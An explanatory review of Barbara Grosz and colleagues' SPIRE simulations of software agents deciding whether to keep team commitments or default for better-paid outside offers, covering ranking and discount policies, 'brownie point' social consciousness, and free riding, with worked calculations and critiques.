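# Barbara Grosz's intention reconciliation research on team commitments and self-interest

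## The problem and the first simulations (1999)

Intention reconciliation is deciding whether to keep an intention or drop it for a new one that conflicts with it. Between 1999 and 2003, the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and her colleagues at Harvard University and at Bar-Ilan University in Israel studied one form of this problem, in software agents that work in teams but each try to maximise their own income. When an agent that has committed to team work receives a better-paid outside offer for the same hour, it has to choose between them. The group wrote a simulator, SPIRE (SharedPlans Intention-Reconciliation Experiments), to find out how a team's rules and the design of its agents affect that choice, and what the choice costs everyone.

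Grosz came to Harvard in 1986 from the research institute SRI International, where she had worked on how computers can take part in dialogue. She became emerita in 2024. Her curriculum vitae (Grosz, 2024) also lists her as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence from 1993 to 1995 and chair of the standing committee of AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, from 2015 to 2018.

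### Commitment and new opportunities

Sullivan, Glass and colleagues (1999) joined two lines of research in *Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork*. One had established that commitment to the joint activity defines collaboration. The other had shown that a rational agent with limited time and computing power must keep adapting its plans as the world changes, but it had dealt mainly with agents planning alone.

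Grosz had helped build the first line of research herself. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) formally modeled what the members of a group must believe and intend to have a plan together, which they called a SharedPlan. The members must mutually believe in some recipe for the action, though it may still have gaps. Each must intend that the group carry out the whole action and that the others succeed at their parts. Individuals or subgroups must also have plans for the parts. In the running example, Kate and Dan make dinner. She makes the appetizer, he makes a lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know Dan's recipe, but she intends that he be able to make his dish, so if there is only one lasagna pan, she cannot also intend to make spinach squares in it.

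That last step follows from one of the model's axioms: an agent cannot hold two intentions that it believes to conflict. The idea comes from the philosophy of action. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, with a role in reasoning that desires lack. As Cariani summarises the account in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, a settled intention rules out incompatible options by default, so the agent doesn't have to keep deliberating from scratch. Sometimes, though, the agent has to reconsider. Cariani's example is a person who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a Broadway musical, and then hears that a favourite artist is playing in the Washington area. It is still unsettled when an artificial agent should reconsider an intention. Cariani finds that the existing principles, where they are detailed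 enough to use, are either too specific to one task or require too much computation.

Together, the two lines of work leave unclear how much a team member may reconsider if commitment defines collaboration. Cohen, Levesque and Nunes had given a strict answer in an earlier model. Their agents keep a joint goal until they believe it has been achieved or is impossible, or until some condition attached to it no longer holds, and they must then tell their partners. Grosz and Kraus also let an agent drop an intention for other reasons, such as a shortage of resources. In their example, Dan's obligations and desires determine whether he works on the cake or watches the evening news. Grosz and Kraus did not specify how he should weigh them, and they left mechanisms for reconciling intentions to future research.

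The 1999 paper takes up that problem with an example from computer systems administration. A student on the team that maintains a university's workstations has committed to upgrading an operating system at a certain time. A friend then offers the student a ticket to a lecture by a Nobel Prize winner at the same hour. If the machine were the student's home PC, only the student's own schedule would matter. The upgrade could wait until the next day, unless that meant missing a film the student would rather see or a tax return due that day depended on it. On the team, the student also has to consider how colleagues will react, because they will have to work together again.

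Sullivan and colleagues assume that communities of agents deal with such cases through social-commitment policies, rules that reward or penalise members for how they treat team commitments. The policy belongs to the community rather than to a single team, because designers will build agents that form different teams at different times. It changes how much an agent gains or loses by defaulting, which means breaking its commitment to an assigned task in order to take an outside offer. The agent still chooses whether to default, because defaulting is sometimes sensible. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, give the example of an agent that abandons a routine file backup to help another system recover from a crash.

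### Why a simulation

This problem resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Grosz and colleagues explain why mathematical results about that game do not carry over. Players of the repeated dilemma face the same game in every round, whereas a SPIRE agent generally faces a different one each time, with tasks and payoffs that depend on what it and its teammates did before. The agent also makes several decisions in a week before it gets any new information, and it does not know what offers its teammates receive or how they value them.

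Goldman and Kraus had formally analysed a similar problem, an electronic market with two sellers and three buyers, but the complexity made larger groups hard to handle. One cannot solve each week separately, because today's action changes tomorrow's payoffs, and one cannot reduce a team to a single representative agent when its members differ. Markov decision processes, the standard mathematics for a single agent making a series of decisions under uncertainty, were not yet ready for self-interested agents that collaborate. A simulation avoids these difficulties, but it shows results only for the settings its designers choose. Grosz and colleagues report that the exact values of tasks and offers do not seem to change the nature of the results so long as certain relations hold, most importantly that outside offers pay more on average than team tasks.

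### A week in SPIRE

Each run in the 1999 experiments simulated 52 weeks, with the same 12 agents and the same group activity throughout. Each week had 40 time slots with 10 tasks in each, or 400 tasks a week. Each task took one agent one slot. There were 20 types of task, with values from 5 to 100 in steps of 5.

At the start of the week, a central scheduler assigns every task to an agent. Agents in a real community would probably negotiate the assignments, but the researchers wanted to study what happens afterward. The simulator then makes between 250 and 350 outside offers a week to randomly chosen agents, or about 25 for each agent. Every offer conflicts with an assigned task. The possible offers equal the task values plus 95, so they range from 100 to 195, and even the lowest pays as much as the best team task.

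If the agent declines the offer, it does its task and earns the task's value, T. If it accepts, it defaults on the task and earns the offer's value, O. The simulator then looks for a replacement among the agents with no task in that slot. A replacement that does the task earns T and no bonus. If no agent is free, the task goes undone. Either way, the default causes a group cost, which all 12 members share equally, including those who have never defaulted. The cost represents the trouble of finding a replacement and, when there is none, the damage to the group's work.

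When the week ends, the simulator updates each agent's score. This is the basis of the ranking policy, the social-commitment policy of these first experiments, which gives the most valuable tasks to the agents with the best record. (The 1999 paper uses the word "rank" for what the 2002 paper calls the score.) Everyone starts at zero, and with the values used in the experiments the rule is

new score = 0.5 × old score − d − 5D

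where d counts the week's defaults for which a replacement stepped in and D those for which nobody did. An agent that defaults twice with a replacement and once without drops to −7. If it then behaves perfectly it climbs to −3.5 after one week and −1.75 after two, so the record fades quickly.

The scheduler uses the scores to assign the next week's tasks. The agent with the highest score receives the N most valuable tasks it can do, the next agent receives the next N, and so on. Agents with equal scores take turns in random order. A larger N makes the policy stronger. In most of the experiments N was 10, so the ranking determined who received 120 of the 400 tasks, and the scheduler assigned the rest at random.

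### How an agent chooses

In these first experiments, an agent compares only two sums of money, its current income and its future expected income. Current income is what the agent earns from the task or offer at hand, less its own share of the group cost if it defaults. Future expected income is what it expects to earn in later weeks from the tasks that the scheduler assigns by rank. In a companion paper, Glass and Grosz added brownie points, an agent's private score of how responsible a teammate it has been.

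The future part is guesswork. An agent knows its own place in the ranking this week and last week, but not the scores of the others or how often they default. It estimates the place it would hold next week if it defaulted and if it did not, works out which tasks would go with each place, and takes the difference. Call that estimated loss L. The agent assumes that the loss will persist, but trusts the estimate less the further ahead it looks, so it multiplies L by δ for next week, by δ² for the week after, and so on. The number δ, always below 1, is the future weight. With C for the group cost, n for the number of agents, i for the current week and M for the last, the agent defaults when

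O − C/n − T > L × (δ + δ² + … + δ^(M−i))

and the sum in brackets equals δ(1 − δ^(M−i)) / (1 − δ). With δ at 0.8, the usual setting, that comes to almost exactly 4 early in the run.

Suppose an agent has an assigned task worth 50 and an outside offer of 145. The settings put the basic group cost at 12/11 of the top task value, or about 109, so that after the defaulter bears its twelfth, the other eleven agents together bear exactly 100, the value of the best task. If nobody can take over the abandoned task, the cost rises by four times that task's value, here 200.

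| | Replacement available | No replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Group cost | 109 | 309 |
| Defaulter's share | 9 | 26 |
| Defaulter's gain this week | 86 | 69 |
| Defaults if L is below | 21 | 17 |
| Change in all agents' total income this week | +36 | −214 |

The bottom row shows why the team needs a policy. With a replacement, another agent does the task and earns the 50, the outsider pays 145, and the group cost is 109, so the agents as a whole are 36 better off. Without a replacement, the 50 is also lost, and the agents as a whole are 214 worse off. The defaulter's own gain is similar in both cases, because other agents bear eleven-twelfths of the extra damage. An agent that looked only at current income would take the offer both times.

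L discourages the agent from defaulting, and its size can be roughly estimated from the settings. If the task types are evenly distributed, the 120 tasks assigned by rank are worth between 75 and 100 each. The top-ranked agent then receives about 1,000 from its ten tasks, and the bottom-ranked agent about 750. One place in the ranking is therefore worth about 23 a week on average. An agent that expects to lose one place by defaulting will keep its commitment, but only by a small margin if a replacement is available.

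The prospect of losing future income restrains agents less towards the end, and not at all in the last week, when there is no future income left to lose. With one week left, the multiplier falls from 4 to 0.8, and the same agent would default if a replacement were available, even if it expected to lose 107 the next week.

### The pilot experiments

Sullivan and colleagues ran three sets of experiments and averaged each result over 30 runs with the same settings but different random tasks and offers. They excluded the first ten weeks of every run from the statistics so that the agents had time to build up different records. Every agent could do every task and was always available. They deliberately chose many outside offers, large deductions and large group costs to make the contrast between agents with and without a reason to care about the team as sharp as possible. These settings account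 for much of the size of the effects.

They first varied N, the strength of the policy, from 0 to 20. At 0, the scheduler assigns all tasks at random and defaulting has no effect on future income. The agents accepted more than 90% of the outside offers in this setting. Group task income (income from team tasks alone, minus group costs) fell to about −2.7, on a scale where 1.0 is what the team would have earned by doing all its assigned tasks. A full week's tasks are worth about 21,000 under these settings, so the team lost about 57,000 a week.

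The agents also did badly as individuals. Individual income, which includes the outside offers, was higher than group task income but still negative on average. Every choice looked profitable to an agent because it counted only its share of the cost of its own defaults. It also had to pay its share of the cost of the other agents' defaults.

As N rose, defaults dropped steeply and both kinds of income recovered. From N = 10 upwards, individual agents earned slightly more than they would have by doing every assigned task, and strengthening the policy further made little difference. The authors attribute this plateau to agents giving up some well-paid offers but saving about as much in group costs. They considered the fall in defaults unsurprising, which seems right. But the experiment does establish that the agents' estimates of future income, though crude, are good enough for the policy to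 work through them. The authors left open for later work whether some agents could profit by free riding on the reliability of the rest.

The second set varied the future weight from 0.4 to 0.8, and again the agents defaulted less and earned more as the weight rose. The multiplier accounts for most of this effect. For most of the run, it is about 1.5 at a weight of 0.6, 2.3 at 0.7 and 4 at 0.8. At 0.5 it never exceeds 1, however many weeks remain, and the agent in the example above would accept a loss of up to 86 next week, compared with 21 at 0.8. Outcomes at 0.4 and 0.5 were particularly poor. The ranking policy can therefore restrain only agents that give substantial weight to later weeks, and a designer can defeat it by building a short-sighted agent.

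The third set of simulations varied task density, the number of tasks in each time slot, from 4 to 12. There were 12 agents, so eight were idle in each slot at density 4 and none at density 12. The share of outside offers for which no replacement was available rose from zero at density 4 to 2% at density 8, 40% at density 10 and 100% at density 12. Agents who defaulted without a replacement lost more money and five times as many points, so the researchers expected fewer defaults as density increased. Instead, the proportion of offers that led to defaults rose gradually and fell only at density 12.

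The researchers were puzzled until they noticed that density also changes what the ranking is worth. At every density, they had assigned each week's 120 most valuable tasks by rank. At density 4 a week has only 160 tasks, so those 120 are three-quarters of the total and range in value from about 30 to 100. At density 10 they are the top 120 of 400 and range only from about 75 to 100. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the gap between the best and worst places in the ranking shrinks from about 680 a week to about 250, so an agent in a busier team loses less by having a bad record. The researchers checked this against the estimates the agents had made during the runs and found that the average expected loss from a default did fall as density rose. At density 12, the certainty that no replacement would come increased the loss from a default enough to outweigh this effect.

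So the ranking policy had weakened as the team grew busier and less able to cover for a defaulter. A designer who foresaw this could raise N along with the density. At density 10, assigning 25 tasks per agent by rank would again cover three-quarters of the week's work and restore the wider range of values. The problem comes from the way the scheduler fills its list and can't be seen in the rule for choosing or in the policy alone, which supports the researchers' case for running a simulation.

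## Adding social consciousness to the agents' decisions (1999 to 2003)

Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, gave the agent an internal motive in addition to the external restraint of the ranking policy, which works by putting the agent's future income at risk. The research was part of Alyssa Glass's undergraduate honors thesis at Harvard. She and Grosz presented a first version at the Agents 2000 conference, according to the computer science bibliography dblp, and published the journal article in 2003.

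The pilot experiments had shown that a choice can look sensible in a single case but be ruinous as a general habit. The systems team can cope if one student skips an upgrade to attend a lecture, but not if everyone does. Glass and Grosz therefore had each agent score its own responsibility in brownie points. The other agents can't see the score and the scheduler doesn't use it, so it is not a social-commitment policy and doesn't get an agent better tasks. It can increase an agent's income only indirectly, because group costs stay low when all the members behave responsibly.

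### How an agent scores itself

All agents begin with the same stock of points. Each time an agent receives an outside offer worth O that clashes with an assigned task worth T, it updates the stock:

if it keeps the commitment: new stock = old stock + O/T

if it defaults: new stock = old stock − T²/O

The gain is largest when the agent turns down a valuable offer to do a minor task, which Glass and Grosz describe as greater pride, and the loss is largest when it abandons a valuable task for a poor offer. In their examples, an agent should punish itself more for neglecting a security check than for leaving a printer without toner, and forgive itself more readily for attending to a sick relative than for going to a baseball game.

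They squared T, the value of the assigned task, in the loss because team tasks are worth less on average than outside offers. Without the square, an agent that defaulted on a task worth 50 to take an offer worth 145 would lose a third of a point, which would hardly matter if it had a large stock of points. With the square, it loses 17.2 points. An agent that refuses the same offer gains 2.9 points, so it needs six such refusals to make up for one such default.

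Glass and Grosz expected other functions with these properties to give similar results, and left them for future research. But the shape they chose has some odd consequences. What matters to the decision is the gap between the two possible stocks, and that gap is not smallest for the least valuable tasks:

| Task value (offer of 145) | Gain from keeping | Loss from defaulting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
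| 5 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 29.2 |
| 25 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| 90 | 1.6 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

Brownie points give an agent a stronger incentive to keep its commitment to a task worth 5 than to one worth 50, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it should forgive itself for dropping minor tasks. The formulas also depend on the unit of currency, since doubling every price would double the losses but leave the gains unchanged.

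### Weighing points against money

The agent now has two figures for each option, its stock of points and its total estimated income (current income plus the weighted estimate of later weeks). To compare them, Glass and Grosz used a standard technique for decisions that involve several kinds of value. The agent divides each figure by the larger of its two possible values, so that the better option scores 1 and the worse one scores less. With w for the brownie-point weight, an option's overall score is

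(1 − w) × normalised income + w × normalised points

and the agent defaults if defaulting scores higher. At a weight of 0, only money counts. At 1, only points count, and the agent never defaults because keeping a commitment always leaves it with more points.

Suppose the agent in the example starts with 200 points (the article doesn't give the starting number) and a replacement is available, so the offer brings in 136 after subtracting the agent's share of the group cost. Suppose also that the agent expects next week's ranked tasks to be worth 800 if it stays and 785 if it defaults, and that it multiplies these values by 4 to allow for later weeks.

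| | Default | Keep | Gap as a share of the larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total estimated income | 136 + 4 × 785 = 3,276 | 50 + 4 × 800 = 3,250 | 0.8% |
| Brownie points | 182.8 | 202.9 | 9.9% |

If the agent considers only money, it defaults and expects to be 26 better off. If it gives brownie points any weight above about 0.07, it stays instead. At a weight of 0.1, it would default only if doing so brought in about 36 more than staying, and at 0.3, only if it brought in about 144 more.

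Because of the normalising, a weight of 0.1 gives brownie points much more than a tenth of the influence. The agent compares a gain of 26 with more than 3,000 of expected income, most of which it will receive whatever it does, but it compares a difference of 20 points with a stock of only about 200.

Their influence also depends on the agent's past behavior. If the agent had 1,000 points instead of 200, it would lose only 2% of them for the same default, and it would take the offer at any weight up to about 0.28. An agent with a long record of loyalty is therefore more willing to default than one that has defaulted repeatedly.

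### When agents know the end date

The experiments used 12 identical agents and mostly the same settings as the pilot experiments, with a brownie-point weight of 0.5 unless the researchers were varying it. In one comparison, some teams knew they would work together for exactly 52 weeks and others did not know when the collaboration would end. An agent that does not know the end date always multiplies its estimated loss by 4. For an agent that does, the multiplier shrinks over time, as in the pilot experiments, to about 3.6 with ten weeks left and 2.7 with five.

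In both cases, defaults rose until about week 25 and then levelled off. In teams with a known end date, they began to climb steeply around week 41, and by the last week there were nearly three times as many as in the other teams, where they had stayed level. Glass and Grosz attribute the level stretch to the agents' stocks having settled. Their account of the earlier rise is less convincing. They say the stock starts high and defaults reduce it, but by their own formulas a shrinking stock should make agents default less, so a growing stock would fit the rise better.

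A larger brownie-point weight reduced defaults, but it did not make behaviour steady when the agents knew the end date, and at high weights behaviour never levelled off. The formulas may explain why even a strong internal motive gives way at the end. In the last week of the worked example, there is no future income to count, so the agent compares 136 with 50. The gap in money is then 63% instead of 0.8%, and the agent would default at any weight up to about 0.86. Because of the normalising, points have much less influence in the last week than in the middle of the run.

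A late surge in defaults also upsets the agents' planning, because each agent expects as many of its teammates to default this week as did last week. Glass and Grosz conclude that designers should never let agents in any environment know exactly how long a collaboration will last. This goes beyond the evidence, because they made the comparison at a single task density and counted defaults rather than income.

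People show a similar end effect. In *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996), 30 students played prisoner's dilemma games that they knew would last ten rounds. More than half of their choices were cooperative through the ninth round, but only 14 of 60 were in the tenth.

Cooper and colleagues tested several explanations of why people cooperate, including a "warm glow" model that resembles brownie points. In this model, some players get a fixed bonus for cooperating, on top of what the game pays. Two cooperators earned 800 each in their game, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 1,000, so a bonus above 200 makes cooperation the best reply to a cooperator. When players met each opponent only once, the model fitted the results well if it allowed for mistakes, with about one player in eight an altruist. It could not account for the ten-round games,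 partly because a fixed bonus gives players no reason to stop cooperating in the last round.

An agent's reward in brownie points depends on the values of the task and the offer, and the effect of that reward depends on how many points the agent already has. The warm glow is a constant bonus, although Cooper and colleagues note that it could be made to depend on past play, which would make the two more alike.

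### How much social consciousness pays

Glass and Grosz then varied the weight from 0 to 1 in teams that did not know the end date. Group task income rose with the weight, as they had expected, because agents with a higher weight default less. Individual income peaked at a weight of about 0.3, rather than near 1 as they had expected, though the differences from neighbouring weights were within the margin of error. They concluded that "good guys" do not finish first. However, the weight made little difference to income, which was always between 1.00 and 1.12 times what the agents would have earned by doing all their assigned tasks.

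They explain that agents with a very high weight turn down offers whose benefits would outweigh the harm to the group. For example, under the pilot settings, accepting the offer of 145 benefits the agents as a whole if a replacement is available, yet an agent with 200 points and a weight of 0.3 refuses it. Without a replacement, accepting seriously harms them, but the same number of brownie points is at stake because the formulas do not factor in whether a replacement is available. This seems a more basic flaw than a weight set too high, because it means the score does not track the good of the group very closely.

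The case for a moderate weight weakened when the researchers changed the task density. They ran teams with 2, 6 and 10 tasks in each time slot and kept the share of tasks assigned by rank at about 30%. Income peaked at a weight above 0 only at density 10. At the lower densities, it was highest at a weight of 0, where the agents had no social consciousness, and roughly flat over a wide range of higher weights. At density 2, weights from 0.1 to 0.7 gave the same income within the margin of error.

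This is to be expected if replacements are plentiful. At density 2, ten of the 12 agents are idle in any slot. Outside offers ranged from 100 to 195, so if a default cost the group about 109, as in the pilot experiments, almost every offer would be worth more than the harm caused by accepting it. Agents that took nearly all of them would then earn the most. The experiments therefore support the claim that agents can be too committed for their own good, but a moderate social consciousness earns them more than none only when the team is busy. The article's abstract appropriately limits the finding to "certain circumstances".

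Income also changed abruptly between weights of 0 and 0.1, with smaller jumps in defaults and group task income. Glass and Grosz suspected that adding brownie points at any weight has a large effect, but they did not isolate the cause. The worked example suggests one, though this inference depends on the assumed stock. At a weight of 0, an agent will default for any gain in expected income, and normalising makes no difference because dividing two sums by the same number does not change which is larger. Once points have any weight, normalising shrinks that gain to a fraction of a per cent, and many defaults that were narrowly worthwhile no longer are.

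Errors in the agents' estimates of lost future income may have contributed. Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus (2000), in *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents*, reported that agents sometimes estimated that defaulting would cost them no future income, when the average loss in such cases was 20. They raised those estimates to 20 and saw somewhat fewer defaults than in the group's earlier experiments. An agent that wrongly expects no loss has little reason to keep its commitment if it considers only money, so even a few brownie points could change its decision, especially on a valuable task.

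Glass and Grosz still advised against a weight of 0, because agents without social consciousness defaulted far more often and had the lowest group task income. They thought most designers would care about both of these as well as total earnings. Total earnings changed little over a wide range of weights above 0, so designers could choose a weight for the level of defaults they wanted without losing much money. The advice against 0 is sound if the team's work has value that its members' pay does not capture, as it would for a university that needs its backups done. If only income matters and replacements are easy to find, the results support leaving brownie points out.

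The best weight also depended on the other settings. When Grosz and colleagues searched again in 2002, with 60 agents and far fewer outside offers, individual income under the ranking policy was highest at a weight of 0.1 and a future weight of 0.4.

An internal motive may have an advantage over penalties when agents are deciding whether to join a team. Teague and Sonenberg's *Investigating Commitment Flexibility in Multi-Agent Contracts* compared fixed penalties for breaking a commitment with brownie points, calculated using slightly different formulas. Agents received two rounds of offers, some requiring collaboration, and could break a first-round commitment to take a better offer in the second. According to Grosz and colleagues' summary, both methods reduced defaults, but penalties generally left the group worse off. Agents avoided the penalty by not committing to joint work when they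 expected a better offer later.

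## Mixed teams, free riders and a second penalty policy (2000 to 2002)

In the earlier experiments, all members of a team made decisions in the same way, but agents from different designers would not. The pilot experiments had also left open whether an agent could profit by being less reliable than its teammates. In 2000, Sullivan and colleagues ran the first SPIRE experiments on such free riders. Each team had 60 agents and 2,000 tasks a week, or about 33 per agent, and the scheduler assigned 600 of these tasks by rank. As before, each agent received about 25 outside offers a week.

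### A spiral at the bottom of the ranking

In one set of runs, some agents had a future weight of 0.80 and the rest 0.95. None knew when the collaboration would end, so agents with the lower weight multiplied their estimated loss by 4 and those with the higher weight multiplied theirs by 19. All had a brownie-point weight of 0.4. The researchers varied the number of agents with the higher future weight from none to all 60.

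Agents with a future weight of 0.95 almost never defaulted. Those with a weight of 0.80 defaulted more often when there were fewer of them, which Sullivan and colleagues explain as a spiral. An agent that defaults drops in the ranking and receives less valuable tasks, which makes the next offer more attractive. It also has fewer brownie points at stake. By the formulas, the difference between refusing and accepting an offer of 145 is about 70 points if the assigned task is worth 100, as it would be near the top of the ranking, but only about 41 if it is worth 75, as it would be near the bottom. So the agent defaults again and stays at the bottom, where it has few places left to lose. When 55 of the 60 agents have the lower weight, most of them rank in the middle, but when only five do, they fill the last five places, where the ranking policy deters them least.

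Agents with a future weight of 0.80 had higher individual incomes than their more responsible teammates, whose weight was 0.95. Their incomes rose with the number of 0.95 agents on the team, because responsible agents keep group costs low. The 0.80 agents earned far less from team tasks, and the team's group task income was higher when more agents had a weight of 0.95. Free riding explains only part of the gap in individual income, since a team of only 0.80 agents also earned more per member than a team of only 0.95 agents. The 0.95 weight was too high to serve the agents' own interests because it made them turn down even very well-paid offers.

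In the other set, all agents had a future weight of 0.80, but only some used brownie points. Those without them defaulted more, by a roughly constant margin. There was no spiral, because the two types were less segregated in the ranking. The agents without brownie points again had higher individual incomes, but this time the difference was small, though statistically significant. Sullivan and colleagues inferred that free riding matters less when the two types default at more similar rates. They advised designers to give agents nearly equal levels of responsibility, but admitted this would be hard to achieve without taking away the designers' autonomy.

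They also reported one contrary result. When they cut outside offers to 10% of the number of tasks, in a team where 55 agents used brownie points and five did not, the five earned less (0.935 against 0.950 on a normalised scale). If that held generally, agents would gain from free riding only when outside offers were unusually frequent, and designers would gain nothing by building less responsible agents for environments with fewer offers.

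### The discount policy

Grosz and colleagues followed up this hint in 2002 and at the same time introduced a second social-commitment policy. Under the ranking policy, an agent's loss from defaulting depends on what all the others do, which it can only guess. The discount policy removes most of this guesswork. The scheduler assigns all tasks at random, picks ten of each agent's tasks, also at random, and cuts the pay for those ten according to the agent's record. The record is again a score that halves every week, but now a higher score is worse:

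new score = 0.5 × old score + d + 1.1D

where d again counts the week's defaults with a replacement and D those without. The second kind counts only slightly more than the first, instead of five times as much, because the score directly determines pay and a larger number would distort incomes drastically. The agent receives this share of the normal pay for the ten tasks:

1.04 / (1 + e^((score − 5)/1.5))

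An agent that defaults equally often every week, always with a replacement, settles at a score of twice its weekly defaults, because the halving then removes exactly as much as the new defaults add. Ten average tasks are worth 525, which gives the following steady states:

| Defaults a week | Score | Share of pay on the ten tasks | Pay lost a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 92% | 44 |
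| 2 | 4 | 69% | 164 |
| 3 | 6 | 35% | 340 |
| 4 | 8 | 12% | 460 |
| 5 | 10 | 4% | 506 |

The first default in a week carries a small penalty, the third carries the largest (176), and the fifth carries only 46. Grosz and colleagues chose this S-shaped curve so that a reliable agent could default occasionally without much punishment. They also note that an agent with a very poor record loses little more by continuing to default. The ranking policy has the same weakness for agents at the bottom of its list.

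A mild group factor further reduces the pay for the ten tasks. It equals 1 − G/(41.25n), where G is a score for the whole group, kept in a similar way, and n is the number of agents. If all 60 agents defaulted once a week, the factor would be about 95%. If only one did, the factor would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The factor represents customers paying less to a company that fails to meet its obligations, so strictly it belongs to the environment, not the policy.

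An agent can predict its pay under the discount policy fairly well. It knows its own score and the formula, and it estimates the group factor by averaging past values. The calculation takes so little computation that the agent can also include the defaults it has already made that week. Under the ranking policy, agents leave these out because each new estimate would need another computationally demanding run of the scheduler. The discount policy can also punish an unreliable agent even when it is the only one that can do a valuable task, whereas under the ranking policy that agent would receive the task at full pay. The experiments did not test this, since every agent could do every task.

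### Comparing the two policies

In the 2002 experiments, the researchers again used 60 agents, but set the number of outside offers at 30% of the number of tasks, or ten per agent a week. With more offers than that, agents can often make up for a penalty with outside income. The researchers first looked for the settings that gave uniform teams the highest individual income. These were a future weight of 0.85 and a brownie-point weight of 0 under the discount policy, and 0.4 and 0.1 under the ranking policy. With these settings, an agent multiplies its estimated loss by 5.7 under the discount policy, but by only about 0.7 under the ranking policy. An agent does better to default less often under the discount policy because defaults also cut its pay.

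Grosz and colleagues had expected some social consciousness to help under both policies. They suspect that agents under the discount policy do not need it because their estimates of future income are more accurate, but they did not test this. The explanation is plausible because they also say that estimates under the ranking policy may understate the harm from defaulting, which brownie points would partly correct.

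The researchers had also predicted that better estimates would raise both group task income and individual income for agents under the discount policy. These agents did default less and earn more from group tasks, but their individual income tended to be somewhat lower because of the pay cuts. The lower individual income is weak evidence against the policy, because the simulator discards the pay it withholds, while a real community could return it to the team. The simulator also applied the group factor only under the discount policy, and the researchers acknowledge that a full comparison would need it under both policies.

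Next the researchers varied the task density. In the pilot experiments, defaults had risen in busier teams because the ranking covered a shrinking share of the work. This time they held that share constant, and defaults fell steadily as density rose. They had predicted the fall but wrongly expected it to come from replacements becoming scarcer. Under the ranking policy, replacements were always available up to a density of two-thirds, and were lacking for only 5% of offers at five-sixths. Defaults fell because more tasks were at stake. When a third of the agents are busy in each slot, the scheduler assigns about four tasks per agent by rank, and when all are busy it assigns 12. The gap between first and last place therefore grows from roughly 100 a week to 300.

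As density rose, individual income fell, as the researchers had expected. Group task income, which they had also expected to fall, rose until density reached five-sixths and fell only when no agent was free to step in. When replacements are available, agents that default less save some group costs but give up more than that in outside income. The discount policy produced the same pattern.

The last of these experiments varied the number of outside offers from 10% to 75% of the number of tasks. The offers came from the same range of values throughout, so the researchers expected agents to accept the same proportion of them. Under both policies the proportion fell. They had not foreseen how quickly accepted offers would use up the available replacements:

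| Offers as a share of tasks | No replacement, ranking policy | No replacement, discount policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 3.8% |
| 75% | 47.8% | 5.6% |

Under the ranking policy, individual income rose until offers reached 30%, then fell as group costs outweighed the gains. Under the discount policy, it rose slightly throughout. Group task income fell under both policies as offers increased. The discount policy's pay cut depends on how many times an agent defaults, not the proportion of offers it accepts, so an agent that receives more offers has to become choosier. The better argument for the discount policy is therefore that it deters defaults more strongly as temptation increases, without anyone having to adjust it.

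### Free riding returns

Grosz and colleagues then mixed agents that had the best settings with slightly less responsible agents. Under the ranking policy, they combined agents with and without brownie points, and agents with future weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Under the discount policy, they combined agents with weights of 0.85 and 0.75. With offers at a moderate 30%, the less responsible agents earned more in all three cases, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

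The hint from 2000 was misleading because the researchers had chosen the settings behind it for teams with a great many offers. When they reduced the offers, the best settings shifted, and the agents with brownie points happened to have settings that suited the new conditions better. The five agents without brownie points were defaulting more than was in even their own interest. Once the responsible agents had the best settings for a uniform team, an agent could gain by defaulting a little more than they did. The 2002 mixed runs did not repeat the 10% case, but they remove the reason for treating it as a general rule.

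This happens because the defaulter keeps all the income from an offer while the whole team shares the group cost. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the less responsible type earned more in a mixed team, but a team of only that type earned less per member than a team of responsible agents. Both types earned more as the share of responsible agents increased.

Grosz and colleagues considered two remedies. A team could expel members that default too often, so that defaulting would put all of an agent's future income from the team at risk. Or it could charge the defaulter a larger part of the group cost. They thought that charging all of it would effectively end defaults and significantly reduce individual income. In the earlier example, an agent that had to pay the full group cost of 109 would refuse the offer of 145, even if a replacement were available and accepting would benefit the agents as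 a whole. A designer would need to know the agents' future offers to set the right charge.

### Are the gains too small to matter?

Their main reply to the problem was that free riders gained very little. They suggested that designers aim for an epsilon-equilibrium, in which no agent could increase its payoff by more than a small amount, epsilon, by switching strategies. Designers would then give every agent the best settings for a uniform team, because a less responsible design would gain its owner almost nothing extra and significantly lower the group task income.

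The experiments do not establish this. The definition covers every alternative strategy an agent might adopt, while each set of mixed runs tried only one, close to the original. The researchers also did not say how large epsilon was. In the 2000 experiments, the less responsible agents gained more from the wider gap between future weights of 0.80 and 0.95 than from the presence or absence of brownie points. That comparison is imperfect, since offers were far more plentiful and 0.95 was already a poor setting, but it gives no reason to assume that larger deviations bring equally small gains.

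A rough calculation from the settings suggests that, under the discount policy, an agent earns more by taking every outside offer than by keeping all its commitments. Its 33 tasks are worth about 1,750 a week, and its ten outside offers average about 148 each. If it keeps every commitment, it earns 1,750. If it takes only its best two offers each week, it earns around 1,900 after the pay cut. If it takes all ten, its pay for the discounted tasks falls to almost nothing, but it earns about 1,475 from the offers and 860 from its remaining tasks, or roughly 2,330 in all. These figures leave out group costs, but in a team of 60 the agent bears only a sixtieth of the costs it causes. At the pilot experiments' basic cost of 109 per default, its share for ten defaults is less than 20 a week.

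By this estimate, an agent that always defaults would earn about a fifth more than a moderate one. The small changes in future weight the researchers tried would not necessarily reveal this. An agent that decides offer by offer is deterred by the second, third and fourth defaults of the week, because each costs more in lost pay than an average offer brings in. A designer who added up the whole week would see that the penalty can never exceed the value of ten tasks. The claim that designers have little incentive to deviate therefore holds, at most, for small deviations.

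### Other socially minded agents

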